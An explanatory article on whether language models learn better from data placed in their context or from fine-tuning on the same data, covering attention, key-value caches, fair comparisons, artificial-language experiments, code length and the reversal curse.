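# When in-context learning beats weight updates on the same data

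## Learning from context and learning by changing weights

A pretrained language model can learn from new data in two ways. In fine-tuning, training on the data changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In in-context learning, a user puts the data in the model's input without changing the weights. The answers improve because the model can draw on the data while it produces them. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) liken fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. They call earlier comparisons of the two mixed and inconclusive.

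*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "so long and thanks for", it assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". To write text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the input and predicts again. Its weights are set in pretraining, when it repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous corpus. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters (weights plus a few similar numbers), and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model learns grammar, some arithmetic and many facts in pretraining, and both learning from context and learning by changing weights start from this pretrained model.

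An invented fact makes the difference between them easy to follow. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, made up several hundred, among them "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." No such metal exists, so pretraining cannot have supplied the answer. Suppose a user has ten sentences of this kind and wants a model to answer questions about them. Some questions only ask for the fact back. Others need it put to work, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. (It would not, because the cold would melt it.)

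### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually works by gradient descent. The user turns each fact into training examples, each with a prompt and the text that should follow it. For each example, the network assigns a probability to each token of the correct text. The loss, a measure of error, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If the correct token is "melts" and the network gives it a probability of 1%, the loss on that token is about 4.6. At 90%, the loss is about 0.1.

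Next the procedure computes the gradient, a list with one entry for every weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Every weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset.

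Each step is small, so training takes many of them. O'Neill and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 and took 24 steps for each fact, with one example per step, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In most runs they used LoRA, a method that trains a compact set of extra numbers, and then merged these into the weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, generally took 200 to 1,000 steps on their invented documents, with 8 or 16 examples in each batch.

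After training, the user can discard the ten sentences and enter a question alone, which the model must answer from what its weights hold about Zorvathine. The change carries over into every later conversation, and nothing undoes it by default. More training can still spoil it, since all the facts share the same weights. When O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into the model one after another, accuracy on the first nineteen fell to 1% if each write had repeated a single statement in two formats, but was 46% if each write had used 24 varied examples.

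In a further experiment, they found that the later writes caused the forgetting. Switching the later facts from repeated to varied examples raised accuracy on the original fact by about 38 percentage points, while the way they had written the original fact made no clear difference. For facts on which the model now failed every question, a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. This suggests that the model had partly lost the ability to use the fact but still retained a trace of it, though the evidence is indirect because it rests on the probability of one sentence per fact.

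### In-context learning

With in-context learning, the user puts all ten sentences in the prompt, followed by the question. The network runs forward as it would on any text, without computing a loss or gradient. The sentences influence the answer through attention, the operation by which a transformer (the standard design for language models) uses information from other tokens when processing each one.

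In each layer, the network multiplies its current representation of every token by three fixed weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and uses those fractions to take a weighted average of the values. The output is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V hold the keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Roughly speaking, when the question mentions Zorvathine, its query can match keys from the sentence about Zorvathine, and the matching values carry information about melting and cold into the prediction. Real networks spread this over many layers, each with many attention heads running in parallel.

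A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the system can compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on more compact substitutes for this cache, treats a cache filled from a long text as, in effect, a representation of that text.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the size of the cache as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and it stores each number in two bytes, so its cache needs 327,680 bytes per token. If the ten sentences take up 300 tokens, their cache fills about 98 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights. A context of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes. The cache grows with every token, whereas fine-tuning can add facts to the weights without making them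 take up more space.

This material is gone when the context ends, and the user has to supply the ten sentences again in a new conversation. Companies do keep caches for a while to save computation and money. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stores the keys and values of a repeated prompt for at least 30 minutes by default on its recent models, or at least 12 hours at a higher price. A later request can use them only if it begins with exactly the same text. The model still hasn't learned anything it could use in a conversation that lacks the text.

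A model can also take only a limited amount of input at once. This limit is its context window, and the model's own output usually counts towards it. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes the window as a "working memory", distinct from the training corpus, and gives its size as a million tokens for most of the current models. It also says that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model and marks fine-tuning as not supported, so customers can adapt the model only through its context.

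Putting a single fact in the context is very effective. In the study by O'Neill and colleagues, Qwen3-4B answered 4% of the questions with no help and 91% with the relevant fact in the prompt. These figures come from lenient grading, which accepts an answer that contains the fact even if it fails to draw the conclusion the question asked for.

### The inner and outer loop

The term "in-context learning" comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who used it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, for the inner loop of a nested process. The outer loop is pretraining, which changes the weights a little at each step across a vast number of documents. The inner loop runs within one context. The weights stay fixed and only the activations change, which are the intermediate results (including keys and values) that the network computes from the text so far.

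The outer loop gives rise to the inner loop because many documents contain small tasks that repeat. For example, a page might list French words with their English translations. A network that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will predict the later lines better, so gradient descent in the outer loop favours weights that let the network do this.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, built the two loops deliberately. They trained a transformer on a large number of classification tasks, a procedure known as meta-training. For each task the network received a sequence of examples and had to predict the label of each one from the labelled examples before it. The outer loop minimised the sum of these prediction errors, averaged over tasks:

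J(θ) = E[ Σⱼ ℓ( f(D₁…Dⱼ₋₁, xⱼ; θ), yⱼ ) ]

In this formula, D₁ to Dⱼ₋₁ are the earlier examples, xⱼ is the new input, yⱼ is its correct label, f is the network's prediction, ℓ is the error and E is the average over tasks. The outer loop consists entirely of gradient descent on J. At test time, the researchers gave the trained network examples from a task and read off its predictions without computing any gradients.

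Kirsch and colleagues count such a network as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as it receives more examples. An inner learner is an algorithm of this kind, produced by outer training and run within a context. Whether a language model contains one in any strong sense is a separate question. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from scratch or recognised tasks from its training.

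Fine-tuning belongs with the outer loop because it applies the same kind of weight update that produced the model, but to a small new dataset. Comparing it with in-context learning on the same new examples therefore means comparing gradient descent with a procedure the model learned through gradient descent.

### What "the same data" and "better" mean

Llama 3.1 405B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, fifty billion times as many as the three hundred tokens of invented facts. To answer the question about the vessel, a model has to know that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C, and that knowledge comes from pretraining whether the new fact is in the context or trained into the weights. A model said to have learned something from one example has learned it from that example plus the pretraining corpus, so the result is little evidence of how either method would do without pretraining.

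Experimenters can keep the answers out of the pretraining corpus, but they cannot remove the other things a model learns from it. Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense words, in sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and confirmed on several of their datasets that a model not trained on those datasets did no better than chance. The model had still learned English and what a comparison is during pretraining.

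One way of learning is more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer examples to reach the same performance. In 2020, in-context learning looked much more sample-efficient than fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for a task, while GPT-3 worked from the 10 to 100 that fitted in its window of 2,048 tokens. But those were the amounts in common use, and nobody had shown that fine-tuning needed so many. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), methods based on fine-tuning often beat in-context learning alone with as few as 10 to 100 examples.

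A model can learn a fact quickly and still be able to do little with it, so generalization is a separate question from speed. Generalization is how well a learner does on cases it has not met. Out-of-distribution generalization, the harder kind, is how well it does on cases that differ systematically from the training examples. For example, a model may repeat that femp are more dangerous than glon but fail to conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. O'Neill and colleagues measured something similar by grading each answer twice, once for containing the fact and once for answering the question. After training on a repeated statement, the first score was 26 to 28 points higher than the second. With varied examples, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points.

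The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, against 2 for a forward pass alone, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, an online guide. For the same ten facts, with 24 training steps each and about 30 tokens per step, fine-tuning all the weights takes around 43,000 operations per weight, done once. Putting the 300 tokens in the prompt takes about 600 operations per weight for every question. On this rough count, which leaves out the computation for attention, fine-tuning takes less computation in total after about 72 questions.

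Caching moves that point much further out for longer prompts. By OpenAI's figures, ten requests that share a cached prompt can cost 2.15 times the price of processing it once, compared with ten times without caching. The 300 tokens here are too few to cache, as the minimum is 1,024. Ghosh and colleagues gave both methods the same data but did not try to equalise computation, because fine-tuning takes a lot of computation during training and in-context learning takes a lot when the model is in use.

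The comparison also bears on a claim that a learner formed inside an AI system during training could outpace the training process that made it. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a paper on how people and neural networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, points out that the inner learner may have a different learning rate, a different way of updating and biases that the outer algorithm lacks. If the inner learner gets more out of the same new examples than gradient descent does, the system's abilities could change faster within a context than through weight updates. Experiments that give both methods the same examples directly test whether it does.

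## What makes a comparison fair

Many early comparisons gave the two methods different examples, and some used different models. When one method wins such a comparison, the cause may be model size, the number of examples, too little training, tuning on extra data, material in the pretraining data, or how the experimenters scored the results.

### Model size

By 2023 several papers had argued that in-context learning generalizes better than fine-tuning to data unlike the training examples. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) that most of these studies compared models of very different sizes. They typically used GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, for in-context learning and fine-tuned a model like RoBERTa-large, with about 350 million. One study also fine-tuned on a full training set while giving GPT-3 only a few examples.

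Mosbach and colleagues repeated the comparison with OPT, a family of open models, at seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each method got 16 examples from either RTE or MNLI, two datasets where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. For example, "The clerk thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the clerk", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does.

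When the models differed in size, in-context learning came out ahead, as it had in earlier work. After 16 RTE examples, the 30-billion-parameter model in context scored 9 points higher on HANS than the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model, and after MNLI examples it scored 7 points higher. Against a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank to 2 points with RTE and vanished with MNLI. At 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning led by 11 points with RTE and 8 with MNLI, largely because OPT models of that size or smaller did little better than chance on HANS in context. Much of in-context learning's apparent advantage had therefore come from using a larger model. It kept one clear lead, of 6 points, when the 30-billion-parameter model was tested on new MNLI examples of the kind it had already seen.

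### Examples that go uncounted

A method can also use more examples than its stated number of shots. Experimenters often choose the prompt wording, the learning rate and when to stop training by scoring the options on a large set of labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this "tuned few-shot learning". They argue that it isn't few-shot learning, since the extra examples could have been used for training. In what they call true few-shot learning, experimenters make these choices using only the few examples.

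In tests of nine models on prompts that ask for facts, such as a person's birthplace, prompts chosen using only five examples scored 5 to 7 points lower than the best prompts, which earlier work had picked using held-out data. ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning on few examples, also lost 2 to 10% across eight tasks when its settings had to be chosen using the training examples alone. *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (2021) points out that in many papers "K-shot" means K examples per label for training and another K for choosing settings, so the method uses 2K examples per label.

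The study by Mosbach and colleagues has a similar problem. Fine-tuning produces many versions of the model, called checkpoints, and the experimenter must pick one. The HANS figures above come from the checkpoints that did best on the familiar data. When the researchers instead picked the checkpoints that did best on HANS itself, the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model went from 2 points behind in-context learning to 6 ahead on RTE, and from a tie to 10 ahead on MNLI. Their conclusion that fine-tuning generalizes better at this size therefore depends on having labelled examples from the test distribution. They found that 50 such examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones, but that is three times the 16 examples the model learned from.

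Knowledge about the task can substitute for examples. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), large models edited the weights of a small one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to make it do simple tasks such as giving the antonym of a word. The edits matched fine-tuning on 16 word pairs, provided the editing model could add what it already knew about the task. Fine-tuning caught up again when it was given the same additions. When the editing models were restricted to the 16 pairs, GPT-6 Astra's score dropped by about 12 points, to 5 to 7 points below fine-tuning. Gemini 4 Argon's dropped by about 5 points and stayed within 3 points of fine-tuning.

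### Too little fine-tuning

Other comparisons are unfair to fine-tuning because they train too briefly. Ghosh and colleagues list several studies in which in-context learning won. One fine-tuned for a single epoch (one pass over the data) and another for two to five. In Ghosh and colleagues' own runs, fine-tuning took a median of 7.5 epochs to reach its best result for Llama-2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama-3, so we would learn little about what fine-tuning can do by stopping a Llama-3 model after one epoch.

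Poor settings can hurt fine-tuning as much as short training does. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* fine-tuned Gemma-2 9B on 23 reasoning tasks, with about 150 examples for most of them. The model averaged 69.7% with a learning rate and number of epochs chosen separately for each task, and 60.2% with one choice for all of them. The same model reached 56.6% in context, so fine-tuning led by 13 points with per-task settings and by under 4 with shared settings.

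### Contamination and incomparable scores

Public test sets get copied across the web and can end up in pretraining data. If a model has already seen the test questions and answers, a few examples may only help it recall the answers. Ghosh and colleagues suspect this happened with Qwen-2.5-7B, which did much better than other models on MNLI with both methods. MNLI came out in 2018 and the model in 2024, so the test set could have been in its pretraining data. The evidence is circumstantial, since Qwen might be better at the task.

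Ghosh and colleagues also worry about how learning is scored. Many studies compare the loss on correct text and take a lower loss as a sign of better learning. But the two methods differ in both the weights and the prompt, and either difference can shift the loss for reasons unrelated to the rule the model is supposed to learn. When Ghosh and colleagues added training examples, the loss fell on valid test strings, but also on invalid strings that closely resembled them. A model can lower both losses just by learning which symbols tend to occur.

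### A test on artificial languages

Ghosh and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, tried to remove these confounds by inventing languages. Each language comes from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that randomly expand symbols into other symbols until only tokens remain. In one grammar, the symbol A10 becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3", A11 becomes "6 5" or "6 4 5", and A12 becomes "9 8 7" or "8 7", each with probability one half. Higher-level rules determine the order of these pieces. The resulting strings are about 50 tokens long, and no model can have learned the rules in pretraining.

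The experiment used six languages, made from two grammars with three alphabets each (digits, Latin letters and tokens that models had barely seen in pretraining). Eighteen open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, learned from 1 to 1,024 strings. Both methods got the same strings without instructions, and the test used 1,024 others. Fine-tuning updated all the weights for up to 50 epochs. For in-context learning, the researchers put the strings in the prompt once or repeated them up to 16 times. They then compared fine-tuning at its best epoch with in-context learning at its best number of repetitions.

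The models are scored on how well they separate valid strings from invalid ones, each made by changing a single token and confirming with a parser that the grammar could not produce the result. For example, "6 5 8 7 3 1" can occur inside a valid string, but "6 4 8 7 3 1" cannot, because a 5 must follow "6 4". A model that has learned the language should give valid strings a lower loss. The score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

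The AUC depends only on how the losses rank. If a long prompt raises the loss on every string by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, which is why Ghosh and colleagues consider it comparable between the two methods. A bias that affected valid and invalid strings differently would not cancel out, but here the two kinds of string differ by only one token.

In distribution, fine-tuning outperformed in-context learning in most models, and its lead grew with more examples. Every fine-tuned model passed an AUC of 0.99 given enough strings (512, for instance). In-context learning came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

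Fine-tuning gave similar results across models. Its AUC, averaged over training sets of 1 to 1,024 strings, ranged from 0.88 for the Llama-3 family to 0.93 for Llama-2. In-context learning varied far more, from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Newer or larger models weren't always better at it: Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral-7B beat the 12-billion version. The in-context figures use at most 32 examples so that the examples fit in every model's context window. OPT's window of about 2,000 tokens, for instance, holds roughly 40 strings. The in-context and fine-tuning averages aren't directly comparable, because the fine-tuning figures include runs with up to 32 times as many examples.

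The short context window does not explain all of the weakness. Llama-3.1-8B has a 128,000-token window, and the researchers gave it up to 1,536 strings. Its loss on new strings fell until it matched the loss on strings already in the prompt, and then both losses rose as the window filled.

Changing a language's tokens while keeping its grammar affected in-context learning much more than fine-tuning. In Qwen-2.5-7B, in-context learning did worst on the tokens that were rare in pretraining, so pretraining affected the results even though the languages were invented.

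The two methods tied out of distribution. The researchers changed between one and five rules of the grammar, so that "1 2 3" became "1 3 2", for example, and tested the models on the new language without further training. Both methods did well only on the closest language. It is hard to see how either could have done much better, because nothing in the training strings suggests that "1 3 2" is allowed. HANS is a different kind of test, since the meaning of "follows from" stays the same and only the sentences change. Fine-tuning won when Ghosh and colleagues tested on genres of MNLI text missing from the training examples. The tie on artificial languages is therefore weak evidence about cases where a learner could in principle work out the right answer.

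The in-distribution result is more solid, but it has limits. Ghosh and colleagues did not search widely over learning rates and batch sizes, which if anything held fine-tuning back. On the other hand, they could choose among 50 epochs for fine-tuning but only five repetition counts for in-context learning. All the languages were context-free, meaning that each rule applies regardless of the surrounding symbols. The strings were deliberately meaningless, which removed the help that a model's prior knowledge can give in-context learning on ordinary tasks. Ghosh and colleagues expect both methods to improve in models above 13 billion parameters, but they did not test any.

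### Code length

AUC and accuracy measure a learner's performance after a fixed number of examples. Learning curves can cross, so which learner does better can depend on that number. Prequential code length avoids having to choose a number by adding up performance along the whole curve.

If a model gives probability p to the answer that turns out to be correct, the code length of that answer in bits is

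L = −log₂ p

A probability of one half scores 1 bit, one quarter scores 2 bits, and certainty scores 0. This is the same loss used in fine-tuning, except for the base of the logarithm. The measure's name comes from data compression, where better predictions allow shorter messages.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain the prequential version with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the first answer, encoded with the model's prediction, and both of them train their copies on it. She encodes the second answer with the updated model, and so on. The total length of her messages is

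L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D₁…Dᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ its correct answer and D₁ to Dᵢ₋₁ the earlier examples. It equals the area under a curve that plots the code length of each answer against the number of examples seen before it, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes. Training a model to predict the next item in many sequences minimises the same sum, averaged over the sequences.

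Suppose a learner answers four yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is always "yes". For each question, it predicts "yes" with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of answers it has already seen and k is how many of them were "yes".

| Question | Answers seen | Probability of "yes" | Code length (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
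| 3 | 2 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 4/5 | 0.32 | 2.32 |

The prequential code length is 2.32 bits. A learner that stayed at one half would need 4 bits, and a more cautious one that used (k + 2)/(n + 4) would need 2.81. After the fourth answer, the original learner gives "yes" a probability of 5/6, so encoding a "yes" takes 0.26 bits. Encoding all four answers with this final model would take only 1.05 bits. The prequential code is 1.27 bits longer because the learner had to predict each answer before seeing it. Donoway and colleagues call this difference the excess description length, though they measure the final model on new test data instead of the training answers.

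The sum is easier to compute for in-context learning, because a single forward pass over the whole list gives the probability of every answer given the earlier ones. With fine-tuning, the exact value requires training a new model for each additional example, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), so researchers usually retrain only after each block of examples. If the toy learner updates only after every second answer, it needs 2 + 0.83 = 2.83 bits instead of 2.32. Scoring in-context learning one example at a time and fine-tuning in blocks would therefore favor in-context learning by about half a bit over four questions. The order of the examples also matters, so both methods should get the same order, or an average over several.

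Prequential scoring also helps with the problem of uncounted examples, because every example first tests the model and then joins the training data. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* used it to choose among 15 combinations of learning rate and epochs without setting any examples aside. The paper still reported accuracy on separate test data, because a prequential score includes the model's early mistakes and so understates how good the final model is.

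A code length is a sum of losses, so the objection to comparing losses applies here too. If both methods start from the same model and predict the same answers, a shorter code means better predictions. But some of the bits saved may come from learning the rule and some from learning that the answers are always "yes" or "no". Code length is useful for measuring how quickly a learner's predictions improve, but the near-miss test is better for checking whether it has learned the rule.

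### Computation

Computation is harder to match than data, because fine-tuning needs most of it before the first question, while in-context learning needs it for every question. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B used about 3,180 billion arithmetic operations to answer a school maths problem without examples, and 29,350 billion with eight worked examples in the prompt. Caching the examples reduced this to 3,340 billion, but the keys and values took up 216 megabytes instead of 25.

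Those eight examples come to about 1,500 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning on them for 40 epochs, the number Mosbach and colleagues used, would take roughly 2.9 million billion operations. Fine-tuning would use less computation in total than an uncached prompt after about 110 questions, and less than a cached one after about 18,000. To equalise computation, an experimenter would first have to decide how many questions the model will answer and whether to cache the prompt, and those decisions have nothing to do with how well either method learns.

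Operation counts are only a rough guide, because speed and power use depend on the hardware, as *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) notes. Searching for good training settings also adds computation. If the experimenter tried 15 combinations before choosing one, fine-tuning would break even with the uncached prompt after about 1,700 questions instead of about 110.

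## New facts: reversals, syllogisms and deductions

The experiments with artificial languages tested whether a model could learn a pattern. Facts add a difficulty, because each one implies others that are missing from the training text. Experiments on invented facts give the clearest evidence that in-context learning can generalize better than fine-tuning on the same data.

### The reversal curse

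A language model fine-tuned on the fact that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* usually can't answer the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", though anyone who learned the same fact could. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

The researchers had GPT-4 make up celebrities, each with a unique description such as "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'". For 30 of the celebrities, every training sentence put the name before the description. For another 30, the description came first. Another 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 training examples.

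When the questions followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time. It produced the right description from a name 50% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match word for word. In the reverse order, its scores were 0% and 0.1%. On reversed questions, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set in four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. The result was the same with other training settings, a different family of models and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents.

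The same models reversed the statements with 97 to 100% accuracy when given them in context. This test was much easier because the prompt included three demonstrations of the task and the relevant statement just before the question, whereas the fine-tuned models had to find the answer among 90 celebrities.

The pattern also appears with real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

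A proper test of the reversal curse checks whether a model has learned the inverse relation, which is not always the original sentence with its two ends swapped. "Dogs are mammals" implies that mammals include dogs, but not that mammals are dogs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore cautions that the curse's usual description, learning "A is B" but not "B is A", can mislead.

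### Why a gradient step works in one direction

Berglund and colleagues suggested that gradient descent is short-sighted: an update on "A is B" depends on how well the model predicts B from A, and takes no account of whether the model will later need A from B. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out mathematically for very small models. In the simplest case, the model is a table Θ with one weight for every ordered pair of tokens. The weight Θ(A, B) is the score for B coming next after A, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

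p(B | A) = exp Θ(A, B) / Σᵥ exp Θ(A, v)

Suppose the table covers four tokens: Hawthorne (A), *Abyssal Melodies* (B), another composer and another work. All the weights start at zero, so each token has a 25% probability of following any token. The loss on "Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", treated as A followed by B, is −ln p(B | A). Its gradient is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for Θ(A, B) and 0.25 for the other three weights in row A. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises Θ(A, B) to 0.75 and lowers the other three to −0.25. This raises the probability of *Abyssal Melodies* after Hawthorne from 25% to 48%.

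The probability of Hawthorne after *Abyssal Melodies* depends only on row B. The loss does not involve that row, so the row's gradients are zero. The probability therefore stays at 25%, even as more training steps bring the forward probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

Real networks do not keep a separate weight for each pair, so training on one fact can affect others. Zhu and colleagues therefore also analysed a model whose tokens share weights through random vectors and which trains on many other pairs in both orders. They proved that if the vectors have enough dimensions, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the one held-out reversal stays high. A similar analysis covers chains of facts. Training on A → B and B → C strengthens those two links but does not necessarily strengthen one from A to C, so the model struggles to get from A to C unless it writes down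 B first.

When a fact is in the context, the weights do not have to store it, because the sentence is in the key-value cache and attention can retrieve the fact given either the name or the title. In "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", the title comes last, so the keys and values of its tokens can carry information about Hawthorne. Queries from a question containing the title can match those keys and retrieve the composer, while queries from a question containing Hawthorne's name can match the words that followed the name and retrieve the title. The network must have learned these matching operations in earlier training.

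The account implies that fine-tuning should teach the reverse direction if it makes the model predict A. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* by training models to fill in masked (blanked-out) words. Ordinary next-token training left Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, near 0% on reversals. Training it to restore masked sentences raised its accuracy to 45% on the fictional celebrities, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86%. When the researchers masked other words but never A, accuracy fell back to 0%.

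Even the models that succeeded seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. The internal representation of a reversed fact was far from that of the original. In the masked Gemma model, a linear classifier given the difference between two facts' representations could not tell whether the facts were reverses of each other or unrelated. This test could have missed a more complicated link between the two directions.

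Fine-tuning can still teach a model reversals that are absent from its training data, if that data includes certain other statements. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 random couples. Alongside each forward fact, such as "the name of Alice's husband is Bob", they included two statements that add no information: "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Bob is Bob". The model then named the wife of a given husband correctly in about 50% of cases, compared with roughly 0% after training on the forward facts alone. For a one-layer model, they proved that gradient descent tends towards a weight matrix that is simple in a particular mathematical sense, and that the simplest matrix fitting the extra statements also encodes the reversals.

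The effect is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but 10% when each name was three tokens long. The method failed when the added statement was "the name of Alice is Alice". Changing the weight decay alone cut accuracy from 55% to 12%. The result shows that next-token training can produce reversals, but it offers little reason to expect them from ordinary fine-tuning.

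### The same documents in training and in context

The in-context test by Berglund and colleagues did not show whether a model could still reverse a fact when its prompt contained thousands of others. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put them all in one long prompt. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones.

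On the 3,600 celebrity examples, the model's reversals were nearly perfect with the data in context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible names because the model always preferred names that had come after a description in training, and the correct names had only come before one. The near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to learn the reversals.

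In-context learning had a smaller lead on simple reversals of comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The dataset has 100 of these comparisons, each in ten training examples with different opening words, and the model had to choose between "less" and "more" in the reversed sentence. The researchers suspected that nonsense words make a long context harder to use. When they replaced the names in the celebrity dataset with nonsense, in-context accuracy also dropped considerably. Tests with nonsense words may therefore understate how well in-context learning works on realistic facts.

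The syllogism dataset has 69 examples, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test names two groups, here yomp and troff, and the model has to pick the right conclusion about them from six statements, in this case "All troff are yomp". Fine-tuning did better than chance, and in-context learning did much better than fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning benefits from word associations. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without any logic. Associations are a poor guide to other syllogisms, such as "Some X are Y" and "Some Y are Z", from which nothing follows about X and Z.

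A larger dataset places such facts in a connected body of knowledge. It copies the structure of 110 real categories of animals and objects but replaces every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word. For example, "gruds" (dogs) are a type of "abmes" (mammals), and abmes are "rony" (warm-blooded), so gruds are rony. The training set consists of 2,200 documents of 4 to 20 sentences, some written like encyclopedia articles and some with questions and answers. Each wrong answer in the test would be true of some other category, which makes it hard to rule out.

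In-context learning did better overall than weight updates, with clear leads on reversals and syllogisms and a smaller one on rephrased training facts. It barely helped with held-out categories. For these, the documents gave only the parent category and the model had to infer everything else from it, which was hard with either method.

Fine-tuned models also got some of the reversals in this dataset right, possibly because other facts pointed to the same answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles, a separate statement that eagles have wings may help it infer that eagles are a type of bird. A model can therefore use association to answer some questions that look like reversals.

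The comparison did not always use the same data for both methods. Long contexts caused interference, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt. Many facts appeared in several documents, which limited the loss of information, but some facts needed for the test could still have been missing. Any such gaps would have put in-context learning at a disadvantage, making its lead more convincing.

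Lampinen and colleagues also tried teaching a procedure instead of facts. They invented "derivatoids", which transform mathematical expressions by rules that resemble those for derivatives. An exponential such as 35ˣ becomes x³⁵, and sin(x) becomes meep(x). For a product u × v, the rule is

u × v → v × u + du × dv

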